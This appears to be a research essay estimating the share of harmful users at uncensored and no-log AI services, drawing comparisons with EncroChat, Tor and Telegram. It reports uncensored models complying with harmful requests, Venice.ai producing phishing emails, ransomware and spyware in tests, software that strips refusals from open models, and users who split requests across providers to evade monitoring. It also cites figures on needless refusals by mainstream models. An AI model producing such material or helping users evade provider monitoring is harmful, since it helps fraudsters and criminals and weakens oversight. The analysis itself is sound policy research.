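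Refusal rates show no steady trend across the industry. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused much less than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused more. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared successive models on prompts about minority groups and found that each developer's refusal patterns mostly persisted. Needless refusals by Meta's Llama models rose slightly, from 6.6% in a Llama 2 model to 8.6% in a Llama 3.1 model.

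### What happens to uncensored services if mainstream models refuse less

If mainstream assistants answer more lawful questions, uncensored services may lose lawful customers and keep harmful ones. The service in the earlier example had 1,980 ordinary customers and 400 harmful ones. If half of the ordinary customers came only because mainstream assistants refused their lawful requests, those 990 people would leave once the assistants started answering. The harmful share would rise from 17% to 29% and the selection ratio would double from 20 to 40, even though no harmful users had joined.

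Harmful users now make up a larger share of the service's subscribers, but the total harm is no greater. It may even fall, because the service has lost 42% of its subscribers and has less money to improve its model. Some harmful users might also leave if mainstream models became more willing to help them. This is a real possibility, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

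How many lawful customers leave depends on what they wanted. Readers of controversial novels and people with medical questions now have little reason to use an uncensored service. Writers of erotica still have a reason, and security researchers and some biologists probably have a stronger one than before. The lawful customers who remain are therefore likely to come mostly from these last three groups.

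### When people move requests and not themselves

Many people use several assistants at once, which economists call multi-homing, rather than choosing just one as assumed so far. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82% of 170 active users had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and 53% had used at least three. These users were enthusiasts, but Zou found similar results in a more representative sample. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% had different main assistants for different kinds of task.

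*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* examined app-store sales figures for seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 and found that big product launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little sign that one leading assistant took users from another. This is consistent with people adding assistants without dropping old ones, though launches that attracted first-time users would have the same effect.

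A person can therefore keep ChatGPT for work and take only the occasional embarrassing question to a private service. Zou's respondents had a motive to do this, since they valued freedom from human review about 60% more for highly sensitive tasks than for non-sensitive ones, though they also had other options, such as a temporary chat with their usual assistant. In the past month, about 10% of respondents had used Perplexity and about 10% had used DeepSeek, many times the share who relied on each as their main assistant. An unmonitored service could likewise have many ordinary visitors and still handle few of their requests.

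Counting requests instead of people can give a very different result. Suppose each of the 100,000 users in the earlier example sends 100 requests a month across all services, and 20 of each harmful user's requests are harmful. Suppose also that 20% of ordinary users send just two of their requests to the unmonitored service, while 40% of harmful users send it all their harmful requests and nothing else.

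| At the unmonitored service | Ordinary | Harmful | Harmful share | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 19,800 | 400 | 2% | 2 |
| Requests per month | 39,600 | 8,000 | 17% | About 100 |

The ratio in the bottom row compares the share of harmful requests that go to the service (40%) with the share of other requests that do (0.4%). If the company published only the number and type of its users, they would look almost like the general population. An investigator who read a sample of its traffic would find that one request in six was harmful.

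Splitting requests also weakens monitoring at mainstream providers. OpenAI's reviewers look at a user's behaviour over time, but a fraudster who uses ChatGPT only for translation and sends his other requests to another provider leaves a ChatGPT history that looks innocent. If OpenAI bans him anyway, he loses a good translation tool but can still use the service that helps him commit fraud.

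## Who uses uncensored and no-log AI services?

No available study counts the harmful and ordinary users of an uncensored or no-log AI service. Researchers have instead measured the number of uncensored models shared online, the applications that run on them, posts on criminal forums, and the amount of text that models process, which are easier to observe. These measurements are good evidence of what people want from such services, but weak evidence about h and o, the shares of harmful users and of ordinary users who choose one.

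### Uncensored models and their downloads

Many uncensored services run on open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually from Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, gathered 17,104 language models from the site and identified 11,598 of them as uncensored.

Testing every model would have taken too long, so the researchers used information about how models were made. A model is probably uncensored if, according to its description, its maker further trained an uncensored model on toxic text. The researchers mapped these links between models and training data, started with 2,436 models whose status seemed clear, and trained a program to infer the status of the rest. To check the results, they gave 55 harmful requests to each of 106 models. The uncensored models answered 69% of the requests without refusing,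 and the censored ones answered 23%.

Most of the 17,104 models came from searches for words such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work), so they were not a random sample. The proportion of uncensored models among the more than 700,000 that Hugging Face hosted in June 2024 was certainly far lower than the 68% in the sample. About three quarters of the 11,598 uncensored models were compressed versions of other uncensored models, made to fit on an ordinary computer, so the number of distinct models is much smaller.

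The download figures are even easier to misread. The most popular model on the list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had nearly 20 million downloads. It is a base model, which the French company Mistral released for other developers to build on. A base model continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained to answer questions or refuse them. Mistral-7B-v0.1 counts as uncensored because it never had safeguards. A developer who downloads it to build a translation tool adds to the total just as a fraudster does.

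Four more base models, all from the research group EleutherAI, are among the ten most downloaded. Together with Mistral's, these general-purpose models had about 50 million downloads. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in all, so these five account for 28%.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) uses a narrower definition that should exclude most plain base models. Its dataset has 8,608 repositories (a repository usually holds one model) whose names, tags or descriptions contained terms such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered". Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, compared with 38.4 million for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary model that many people run at home. Some of the 8,608 may not be uncensored, since "roleplay" was one of the search terms and a storytelling model can keep its safeguards.

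No one can convert downloads into users, either. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person. A rented server may download the same model again each time it starts, while an application with thousands of customers may need only one download.

The supply of uncensored models is growing. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered with one popular technique for removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. In Sokhansanj's data, 1,303 accounts offered such models, but the five most popular received 60.6% of the downloads and the top 20 received 85.8%. Most of the large suppliers seem to be individuals or small teams. Researchers can count suppliers because they publish under account names, but people can download the models without using one.

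### Would these models be useful to harmful users?

Sokhansanj also tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Size made little difference, as some models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as models with 70 billion.

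An earlier draft of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* gave the figures as 74.1% and 18.8%, which still circulate. The published version used a better automatic grader. On a sample of 300 answers, the new grader agreed with a human on 99.7% of judgments about whether the model had complied, compared with 89% for the old one. Sokhansanj published a two-page notice on the article in January 2026, and anyone who relies on the exact percentages should check them against it.

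Both versions count vague answers as compliance, so an 80% compliance rate doesn't mean that 80% of the answers would help a criminal. But the gap between modified and unmodified models is large enough to show that a harmful user who has been refused elsewhere could gain by switching. A novelist or a security researcher could too, and the test doesn't measure which of these users switch.

### What the applications offer

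Applications are more direct evidence about users than model files are, because someone built each one for a purpose. Lin and colleagues searched seven online directories of AI tools and found 188 web applications that seemed to offer uncensored text. They could identify the underlying models for 65 of these, and 52 of the 65 used at least one uncensored model. The table compares what the 52 applications offer with what developers say the 11,598 models can do. A model or an application can appear in more than one row.

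| Purpose | Models described as suited to it | Web applications offering it |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored answers or chat | 5,056 (44%) | 15 of 52 |
| Erotic or other NSFW role-play | 3,446 (30%) | 37 of 52 |
| NSFW storytelling | 2,369 (20%) | 8 of 52 |
| Hacking | 413 (4%) | 10 of 52, including malicious code |

Lin and colleagues classify NSFW role-play and storytelling as malicious, along with hacking, and count 43 of the 52 applications as offering malicious services. But an adult who writes erotic fiction with a chatbot is a lawful evader in the sense used here. Excluding the erotic services leaves ten malicious applications.

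Even some of those ten may serve lawful customers, such as security teams. One of them, WhiteRabbitNeo, is marketed as a "cybersecurity co-pilot", and its home page displays sample questions about attacks.

The figure of 37 out of 52 is not a market share, however. Two of the seven directories list only erotic chatbots, and the initial search included every application they listed. From the other five, it included only applications that matched terms such as "uncensored". This method was bound to find a lot of erotic role-play and would miss any criminal service that stays out of public directories.

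A separate search of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not use the erotic directories and found 229 open-source applications that ran on uncensored models. Most were for harmless purposes such as processing documents or running a private assistant at home. Lin and colleagues classified only 14 as malicious, all of them for NSFW role-play or storytelling.

A keyword search of three criminal forums returned 16,106 listings, of which only 32 concerned uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced members advised people who wanted to run something similar on their own computers. The main uses were erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. These listings show that some offenders use uncensored models, but there are far too few to measure how many.

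Erotic role-play is the largest category of use, and some of it is unlawful. Muah.AI, a role-play service whose paid plans start at $19.99 a month, has more than 14,000 active users according to its page on the chat platform Discord. After someone hacked the service, the news site 404 Media found prompts describing child sexual abuse in the data. Muah.AI prohibits such prompts and has begun to remove them, but Lin and colleagues report that some users have tried to get around the rules.

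### How much of the traffic is role-play?

The best evidence of what people do with open-weight models comes from OpenRouter, a company that passes its customers' requests to more than 300 AI models from different developers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure text. An automatic classifier had sorted about 0.25% of the requests by topic, using the first 1,000 characters of each, and the researchers did not read any conversations themselves.

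Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed, and programming another 15% to 20%. Across all models, open and closed, nearly 60% of role-play tokens were labelled as role-playing games, 15.6% as resources for writers, and 15.4% as adult content. If open-weight models had the same split, adult role-play would be about 8% of their traffic. The true figure may be higher, because the labels were based on only the first 1,000 characters and a story can turn sexual much later.

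Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people use open-weight models for role-play partly because content filters restrict them less. That would make many of these users lawful evaders. But open-weight models are also cheap, which matters to someone who chats for hours, so some users may have switched only for the lower price. Closed models still handled about 42% of role-play tokens in late 2025, down from about 70% in May, so a good number of role-players were evidently satisfied with a mainstream model.

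When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter in October 2025, only one of its 529 models was uncensored. The site's open-weight traffic therefore shows what people do with ordinary open-weight models, which refuse whatever their developers trained them to refuse. People who wanted a fully uncensored model mostly used other services or ran one at home.

The classifier also had no category for harm, so it would probably have labeled a request for a phishing email as writing and a request for malware as programming. OpenRouter classified requests only from customers who agreed to it in return for a discount, and someone planning a fraud has good reason to decline. The sample therefore probably contains too few harmful users, and the classifier would not have identified the ones it did contain.

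Token counts also overstate the importance of users who have long conversations, because a chatbot usually rereads the whole conversation each time the user sends a message. Suppose a role-player sends 50 messages a day and the model processes 6,000 tokens of story each time, for a total of 9 million tokens in a 30-day month. In the same month, a fraudster asks for 100 phishing emails at 900 tokens each, for a total of 90,000. If a service had equal numbers of such role-players and fraudsters, fraud would make up only about 1% of its tokens.

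The OpenRouter data make it likely that people who want stories and games are a large part of the demand for open-weight models, but they don't set an upper limit on the number of harmful users. The data are also a year old, and programming grew from about 11% of all OpenRouter tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. Role-play may now be a smaller share of the traffic even if as many people do it.

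### Venice.ai

Venice.ai is the clearest case of a lawful company that promises both privacy and an uncensored model. Erik Voorhees, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, founded it with Jesse Proudman in 2024. According to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026), Venice offers more than 200 open and proprietary models through one website. Its free version keeps some safeguards, and subscribers who pay $18 a month can switch them off. Conversation history stays in the customer's browser.

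Venice presents itself as a private and unrestricted alternative to mainstream chatbots such as ChatGPT. CPO Magazine says that it has never marketed itself to criminals, but they have noticed it anyway. *Unleashed AI*, Taylor's article for the phone-security company Certo, quotes members of hacking forums who recommended Venice as "private and uncensored AI". One member repeated the company's selling points almost word for word, saying that it "doesn't spy on you" and doesn't censor answers.

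Certo's staff then tested the service themselves by asking for a phishing email, a program that secretly records what someone types, ransomware, and an Android app that listens through the phone's microphone. Venice produced all four, though it added a warning about ethical use to the ransomware. CPO Magazine is more cautious about the results, describing the malicious code as basic and far from automating every step of an attack. Certo also has a commercial interest in the subject, since its article advertises its own product for detecting malicious apps.

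These tests show that Venice can help a harmful user, and the forum posts show that some people who might misuse it know about it. But Taylor does not count the posts or the people who subscribed after reading them. Even with an exact count of criminal subscribers, we would need the total number of customers to calculate what share are criminals.

Suppose 500 criminals subscribe to Venice and 1% of all AI users are harmful. If Venice had 5,000 customers, 10% of them would be criminals and the selection ratio would be about 11. If it had 500,000 customers, 0.1% would be criminals and the ratio would be about 0.1, so harmful users would be rarer at Venice than among all AI users. The forum posts would look the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to estimate the selection ratio, or even to determine whether it is above or below 1.

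The company's finances weakly suggest that most of its customers are ordinary. In July 2026 it raised $65 million at a $1 billion valuation. Ten thousand criminals paying $18 a month would bring in only about $2.2 million a year, so the investors must expect revenue from a much larger group of people or from businesses. This is evidence only of what investors expect, however.

### Services sold to criminals

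Some services have no lawful brand to protect. Sellers on hacking forums have advertised WormGPT and FraudGPT as versions of ChatGPT without limits, at prices that Taylor puts at hundreds or thousands of euros. Customers often get little for their money. Lin and colleagues found that the advertisements for WormGPT and a similar product, NanoGPT, listed the underlying model as GPT-J-6B, an old EleutherAI base model that anyone can download for free.

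A service like this has almost no ordinary customers, apart from a few researchers, journalists and undercover police officers. Its selection ratio must be very high, because few people without criminal plans would pay so much for a weak model from an anonymous seller. But it probably has few customers. If a criminal service has 1,000 customers, 900 of them criminals, and a lawful uncensored service has 200,000 customers, 1% of them criminals, then the lawful service has 2,000 criminal customers, more than twice as many as the criminal service.

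Criminals have reasons to prefer the lawful service to products made for them. It costs less, is easy to find, and may run newer models. They may also trust it more, because many forum members suspect those products are traps. CPO Magazine calls Venice the first "brand name" chatbot among malicious hackers.

Services that advertise to criminals are a poor guide to the whole market. They attract attention from security companies and the press because they are the easiest to identify and condemn. All of them could disappear while the number of criminals who use uncensored AI increased.

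### Do harmful users need an uncensored service?

There is evidence that harmful users also use closely monitored services. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots with safeguards to plan mass violence and to make sexual deepfakes of children. OpenAI also makes a large number of child safety reports. One person can cause many reports, but they still show that a great deal of abusive behaviour takes place, or at least begins, on monitored services.

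Whether an offender needs an uncensored model depends on whether his requests look harmful. A fraudster can ask a mainstream assistant to translate a letter or make it sound more official, and the request gives no grounds for refusal. A request for ransomware or for sexual material about a child is recognisably harmful, so we should expect h to be higher among offenders who want these things. An uncensored service may therefore attract a small share of fraudsters but a large share of people who want malware.

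An offender can also use different models for different parts of the same crime. Sokhansanj cites a demonstration in which researchers developed ransomware using both an uncensored model and a more capable model with safeguards. Lin and colleagues identified 52 uncensored applications, 71% of which also offered customers a censored or closed model, such as GPT-4o.

Recent attacks on computer systems fit this pattern. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other companies' models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

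Resold access gives a harmful user some of the protection that no-log services promise. A ban closes someone else's account, and a report to the police may name the wrong person. The provider can still read the user's requests, however, and the model can still refuse them. For an offender who fears arrest more than refusals, resold access may be a better choice than a lower-quality uncensored model.

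The other alternative is to run a model at home, where no company sees what the user does with it. NPR reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted an AI to make scam calls was advised to try software that removes refusals from open-weight models. The article also mentions security researchers, people who generate pornography, and police forces that might use such models to simulate terrorist attacks. These examples are anecdotal, as NPR points out, and the chat room member may have been boasting.

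These alternatives lower h for hosted uncensored services, because a harmful user who is satisfied with a mainstream model, a resold account or a model on his own computer doesn't need to subscribe to one. They may also lower o, since role-players can run models at home too. Unless we know which effect is larger, we can't tell whether the alternatives raise or lower the share of harmful users among hosted services' customers.

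### What nobody can count

Whether anyone can measure a service's users depends on who can see the conversations.

| How the person uses AI | Who can see the requests | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream assistant that stores conversations | The provider | Numbers of bans and reports, if the provider publishes them |
| Hosted no-log service | The provider, but only while it processes a request | Price, advertising, and customer numbers if the company discloses them |
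| Encrypted service that locks the provider out | Only the user | The same |
| Open-weight model on the user's own computer | Only the user | Downloads, which do not reveal users |

A service that keeps no records cannot later work out what its customers were doing. It may know how many people pay, and it can describe the customers it hopes to attract. If it says nearly all its customers are law-abiding, it may well be right, but neither the company nor its critics can check.

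Comparing providers by reported abuse is biased against those that monitor. OpenAI looks for abuse and publishes the number of reports it makes, while a no-log service that never looks has nothing to publish. OpenAI would therefore appear to have the worse customers even if the no-log service actually did.

A no-log service could learn a little about how customers use it without breaking its promise. OpenRouter's classifier works in memory and keeps only the totals for each topic. A service that could read its customers' messages could do the same, and would then know how much of its traffic was fiction, programming or medical advice. But these totals would not separate harmful requests from lawful ones, and customers who had paid for privacy might object to any program that sorted their messages.

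Outsiders mostly depend on accidents to learn how people use these services. The public learned about abusive prompts on Muah.AI because the service had stored them and a hacker took them. Such evidence shows that a problem exists, but it comes only from services that kept data, so it cannot show how common the problem is on services that really keep nothing.

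## What do encrypted phones, Tor and Telegram show about who chooses unmonitored services?

Outsiders have learned more about who used some older services that promised freedom from monitoring than about who uses any no-log AI service. French police put spyware on tens of thousands of EncroChat phones, researchers ran part of the Tor network, and other researchers spent a year inside criminal channels on Telegram. All three services made it harder for the authorities to see what users were doing, but they attracted very different mixes of people.

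### EncroChat and Sky ECC

EncroChat sold modified phones that looked ordinary but could start a second operating system with encrypted apps for messages, calls and notes. Users could set messages to delete themselves, or erase the whole phone by entering a code on the lock screen. According to Eurojust and Europol (2020), the European Union's agencies for judicial and police cooperation, a phone cost about €1,000 and each six months of service cost €1,500. The first year cost about €4,000 in total.

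The company advertised on a website, but customers could buy only from resellers who operated in secret. In *A.L. contre la France et E.J. contre la France* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights describes a sales manual that investigators found on the phone of an Australian reseller whose main business was cocaine. The manual recommended payment in cryptocurrency and warned against deliveries large enough to attract the police.

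The spyware began collecting EncroChat messages on 1 April 2020. When the operation was revealed on 2 July, British and EU agencies described the service's users differently. Britain's National Crime Agency counted 60,000 users worldwide, about 10,000 of them in the UK, and said the "sole use" of the service was to plan drug deals, money laundering and murders. Eurojust and Europol said only that "a very high share of users" were presumably involved in crime.

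French judges recorded more detailed figures when they renewed permission for the spyware. By 29 April, investigators had linked 242 of the 380 active phones in France (64%) to crime, mostly drug trafficking. The other 138 were idle, or nobody had read their messages yet. By 26 May, investigators had linked 317 of 454 phones (70%) to crime, and the rest had few or no usable messages. In Eurojust's *L'enquête EncroChat en France* (2020), the French authorities put the criminal share at more than 90%, which they said meant everyone who had actually used the phone.

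These figures are compatible with the British claim but don't prove it. The phone of an innocent owner who sent few messages would be among those left unclassified, and investigators, not a trial court, decided which phones were criminal. An earlier sample also fits the claim. Before they had the spyware, investigators read every note they could decrypt from EncroChat's server, whether or not it looked suspicious, and concluded that all 3,477 were linked to illegal activity.

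Even the lowest French figure implies strong adverse selection. If all 138 unclassified phones belonged to innocent people and 1% of French phone users are serious criminals, the odds that an EncroChat user was a serious criminal would be 242 to 138, compared with 1 to 99 in the population. That gives a selection ratio of about 174. The ratio would still be about 33 if 5% of phone users were serious criminals.

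Arrests are a much worse guide to the criminal share. Three years after the operation, Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) reported 6,558 arrests worldwide, equal to about 11% of the estimated 60,000 users. The criminal share could be lower than 11%, because some suspects may be innocent and others, such as a courier identified from a trafficker's messages, may never have owned an EncroChat phone.

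The share could also be far higher, because the police didn't try to arrest every criminal on the network. The National Crime Agency gave priority to the groups that did the most harm, and its officers had to match nicknames to real people before they could arrest anyone. The spyware also reached only 39,571 of the more than 66,000 devices that EncroChat had distributed since 2016.

The French authorities invited EncroChat users who had acted in good faith to ask to have their data deleted, and the French government told the court that nobody had done so. This is weak evidence that no such users existed, because applicants had to identify themselves to the police unit investigating the network, and many users had presumably followed EncroChat's advice to throw their phones away.

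Defence lawyers object that the police intercepted everyone's data without grounds to suspect each person, and the legal review *EncroChat* makes the same point. German police later opened an investigation into every EncroChat user in Germany, according to Computer Weekly's *European Court of Justice ruling on EncroChat*. The defence lawyer Christian Lödden told Computer Weekly that a similar operation against Sky ECC, a rival network, was "like fishing with dynamite". If 5% of the 39,571 EncroChat devices belonged to law-abiding people, the police may have copied the private data of nearly 2,000 such people.

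Lawyers also say that they can't check how the authorities select evidence. Fair Trials' *Gert Raal Margus Reudolph v. Estonia Joint Written Intervention* (2026) argues that in cases built on ANOM, a phone network that the FBI secretly ran, neither the defence nor the court can see all the messages from which the authorities chose the evidence. Estimates of the criminal share have the same problem, because outsiders have to rely on the authorities' description of messages they cannot read.

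Sky ECC presented itself much more like a lawful business. Computer Weekly's *Police crack world's largest cryptophone network* (2021) reports that its phones cost €900 to €2,000 and that people could buy them online. Its website had case studies for lawyers, universities, medical organisations and journalists. The company denied being the "platform of choice for criminals" and said it immediately deactivated any account used for crime. Belgian police, who broke into the network with Dutch police, asked anyone who used a Sky phone lawfully to come forward.

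The location of Sky's customers is evidence of who they were, and it doesn't depend on how the police read their messages. About a quarter of the 70,000 active users were in Belgium and the Netherlands, which together have fewer than 30 million people. Use was heaviest around the port of Antwerp, an important destination for smuggled drugs. Lawyers and journalists have no obvious reason to gather near a port, so traffickers were probably a large part of the market, though location alone can't show how large.

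### Tor

Tor is free software that hides who is visiting which website. It encrypts traffic in layers and passes it through a chain of volunteer-run servers, so no single server can link the user to the site. Tor also gives access to hidden services, which are websites that conceal their location and can be reached only through Tor.

Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020), in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network*, used data from entry nodes, the first servers a Tor user's traffic passes through, to estimate how many people use Tor for harmful purposes. An entry node sees the user's internet address, which reveals the country, but not which site the user visits. The pattern of traffic can still indicate whether the user is connecting to a hidden service or an ordinary website. The study treated visits to hidden services as probably harmful.

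On an average day in an average country, about 6.7% of Tor users connected to hidden services. This average gives every country equal weight, however many Tor users it has, so the share of all Tor users worldwide could be different. For example, if 20% of users visit hidden services in a country with 100 users and 5% do in a country with 100,000, the average of the two countries is 12.5%, but only about 5% of all the users visit hidden services.

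A visit to a hidden service is also an imperfect sign of harm. Some newspapers run hidden services so that readers and sources can reach them safely, and people can send threats or attack computers through the ordinary web. In *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, Lindner accepts that this distinction between hidden services and the ordinary web is rough, and isn't very worried about adults who buy marijuana, but argues that most hidden-service traffic goes to socially harmful content.

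Earlier research gives this some support. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* cites a 2013 analysis that found child sexual abuse material on 206 of 1,171 Tor hidden services (17.6%). It also cites measurements in which these sites received the most visits.

If 6.7% of Tor users really were harmful, and 1% of all internet users were, Tor's selection ratio would be about 7. Under the same 1% assumption, EncroChat's ratio was 174, even with the user of every unclassified phone counted as innocent. The two studies of users define harm differently, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

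Jardine and colleagues also compared countries by political freedom, using ratings from the American organisation Freedom House. In free countries, about 7.8% of Tor users visited hidden services, compared with 6.7% in partly free countries and 4.8% in those that were not free. Censorship may explain the difference, because it gives ordinary people in Iran, Russia and China a reason to use Tor just to read the news, and they make up a larger share of Tor users there. The higher rate in free countries therefore need not mean that people's character or laws lead them to use Tor for worse purposes.

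Suppose 78 of 1,000 Tor users (7.8%) in a free country visit hidden services. If the government then introduced censorship and 625 more people installed Tor to read ordinary websites, the same 78 visitors would be 4.8% of users. In the sorting formula, o would have risen while h stayed the same. Refusals by mainstream AI assistants can raise o for an uncensored service in the same way.

### Messaging apps with very large audiences

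WhatsApp encrypts conversations so that the company can't read them, which is much of what EncroChat's customers paid for. Criminals use WhatsApp, but so do billions of other people, most of whom didn't choose it for its encryption.

An app this widely used can't have a high selection ratio. The ratio is h/o, and h can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 1/o. If 80% of ordinary people use an app, its selection ratio is at most 1.25, even if every criminal uses it. A service that only 0.5% of ordinary people use can have a ratio of up to 200.

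Telegram is easier to study than WhatsApp because researchers can join its channels and groups. Its technical protection is also weaker, since only its "secret chats" are encrypted so that the company can't read them. For most conversations, freedom from monitoring has therefore depended on company policy. In *Stayin' Alive* (2026), Marjanov, Tsuchiya and colleagues explain that Telegram's apparent privacy and its refusal to cooperate with the police attracted communities that struggled to survive elsewhere. The same features attracted millions of people who wanted to avoid censorship or organise protests.

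The researchers collected messages from 1,521 channels and groups that traded in stolen data, such as passwords and payment card numbers. They observed about 252,000 distinct users, or 0.025% of Telegram's roughly 1 billion. The true number is higher, because most channels hide their member lists, and the researchers couldn't see members of those channels who never posted. The average channel had about 2,600 members, so if nobody belonged to more than one, the 1,521 channels would have about 4 million members, or only 0.4% of Telegram's users. People involved in other kinds of crime would add to that share.

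Even 252,000 is about four times EncroChat's entire customer base. Telegram therefore probably had more criminals, although EncroChat's users were much more likely to be criminals. But a buyer of stolen passwords may do less damage than a cocaine wholesaler, so these numbers can't be used to compare total harm.

### Why the users were so different

| Service | Price | How people got it | Main drawback for ordinary users | Evidence about its users |
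|---|---|---|---|---|
| EncroChat | About €4,000 for the first year | Secret resellers | Price, and a closed network | Investigators linked at least 64% of active phones in France to crime |
| Sky ECC | €900 to €2,000 per phone | Website and authorised partners | Price | A quarter of users were in Belgium and the Netherlands |
| Tor | Free | Download | Slow, and once hard to configure | 6.7% visited hidden services in an average country |
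| Telegram | Free | App stores | Few | Researchers saw 252,000 users in stolen-data channels, out of 1 billion |

Price explains much of the difference. A French judge reasoned that EncroChat's high price limited it to customers who could quickly earn the money back. A trafficker with 100 kilograms of cannabis to sell could earn it back, and also had a long prison sentence to avoid. Someone who just wanted private conversations could get similar encryption from WhatsApp for free.

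The way EncroChat phones were sold and used added to the effect. An ordinary person would have had to find a reseller in the criminal underworld, and could then have used the encrypted apps only with other EncroChat customers. Few of their friends or relatives would have had one of the phones, while a trafficker's partners might all have had one already.

WhatsApp encrypts messages by default, so its users don't have to choose encryption. If they had to find the option deep in the settings, the people who turned it on would be a more unusual group. A private mode in a mainstream AI assistant should work the same way. If it were the default, its users would be much like the assistant's users as a whole, but if people had to seek it out, those with something to hide would probably be overrepresented.

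Tor's developers wanted ordinary users because anonymity, unlike encryption, requires people other than the two who are communicating, as Dingledine and Mathewson explain in *Anonymity Loves Company* (2006). If an observer knows that Alice, Bob and Carol all use a network, but not which of them is talking to Dave, each of them has two other people to hide among. An intelligence agency that built a network only for its own staff would gain no anonymity, because observers would know that every connection came from the agency.

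A system with stronger technical protection can be less safe if it is hard to use. Some anonymous email networks delay messages so that an observer can't match the sender to the recipient by timing. But if the delay drives most people away, the few who remain are easier to identify. Dingledine and Mathewson conclude that users should sometimes choose the faster network, even though a strong attacker could defeat it.

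An anonymity network also needs respectable users. In their example, a person who shares a network with a thousand Communists is anonymous, but everyone assumes that this person is a Communist too. The more cancer survivors use Tor, the safer it is for human rights activists, while amateur hackers make it worse for everyone. They also warn that a disreputable network may attract a powerful attacker willing to identify every user to find a few bad ones. The police did much the same to EncroChat 14 years later, although evidently more than a few of its users were bad.

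An encrypted AI service keeps conversations equally secret no matter how many customers it has. But a bank or the police might learn who its paying customers are, and what they conclude about them will depend on the service's reputation. Ordinary customers therefore have a reason to want harmful ones kept out, and harmful customers benefit when more ordinary people join.

Lawful uncensored AI services are much closer to Tor than to EncroChat in price and in how they are sold. Venice.ai sells openly for $18 a month, which excludes far fewer ordinary people than EncroChat's €4,000 a year. A criminal majority like EncroChat's is therefore unlikely, but the mix of users could still be harmful because most people have little reason to pay for a second assistant.

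The phone cases probably also exaggerate how criminal the customers of privacy companies usually are. The French police started investigating EncroChat because its phones kept turning up in drug cases. A similar company with mostly law-abiding customers would have been much less likely to be investigated, and without an investigation nobody would have counted its users.

### Where the phone networks' customers went

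When authorities closed one encrypted phone network, some of its customers moved to the next. The FBI shut down Phantom Secure, a Canadian company, in 2018. After police broke into EncroChat in 2020, many of its users switched to Sky ECC, according to the Dutch police. Belgian and Dutch police then broke into Sky, and American prosecutors closed it in March 2021. Some Sky customers bought phones from ANOM.

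The FBI controlled ANOM from the beginning and received a copy of every message. ANOM's distributors, who didn't know this, described it as "designed by criminals for criminals" and sold it to people they knew were involved in crime. *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, 2021) says that every user had a criminal purpose. This is easier to believe than the equivalent claim about EncroChat because of how ANOM's distributors chose their customers.

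The office also says that demand for ANOM increased after EncroChat shut down and "grew exponentially" after Sky did, but it doesn't give user numbers from before and after. By June 2021, when the FBI revealed the operation, distributors had sold more than 12,000 devices. Even if each had gone to a different former Sky customer, only about 17% of Sky's 70,000 users would have had one. The rest had moved to another service, stopped using special phones, or not yet found a replacement. This shows that some criminals moved to a new network, but it doesn't show that closing the old ones had no effect.

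Moving was fairly easy for those who did. The old network had closed, so nobody could stay on it. A trafficking group might need only a dozen phones and could replace them all at once. The resellers had regular customers and presumably wanted something new to sell them.

The closures also affected total harm, because so many criminals used these networks that the evidence against them was concentrated there. Investigators obtained more than 115 million EncroChat conversations. The National Crime Agency says it used the messages to prevent more than 200 threats to people's lives, and the FBI says it prevented more than 150 through ANOM.

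A no-log AI service would have fewer old conversations for the police to seize, but this wouldn't necessarily protect its customers. Sky deleted undelivered messages from its servers after 48 hours, but the police intercepted and stored its encrypted traffic, and later worked out how to read it.

### Why criminals mostly stayed on Telegram

French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024. The authorities accused him of, among other things, refusing to cooperate with their requests to delete illegal content. The next month, Telegram announced that it would share users' phone numbers and internet addresses with the police in a wider range of criminal investigations, not only terrorism cases. The number of groups and channels it blocked had already risen sharply, to more than 200,000 on some days, according to heise online's *Telegram blocks one million groups and channels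 per month* (2024).

Telegram blocked more than 43.5 million groups and channels in 2025, according to Check Point's *Telegram's Crackdown in 2026 and Why Cyber Criminals Are Still Winning* (2026). Telegram's own total is 44,085,169, as reported in Hüseynzadə's *Telegram blocked over 44 million groups and channels in 2025* (2026). Telegram lists another 30.9 million so far in 2026.

About 2% of the groups and channels that Telegram blocked in 2025 involved child sexual abuse material, and about 0.5% involved terrorism. The rest broke other rules, and a group that reopened after each ban would be counted every time, so the total number blocked isn't a count of criminal communities.

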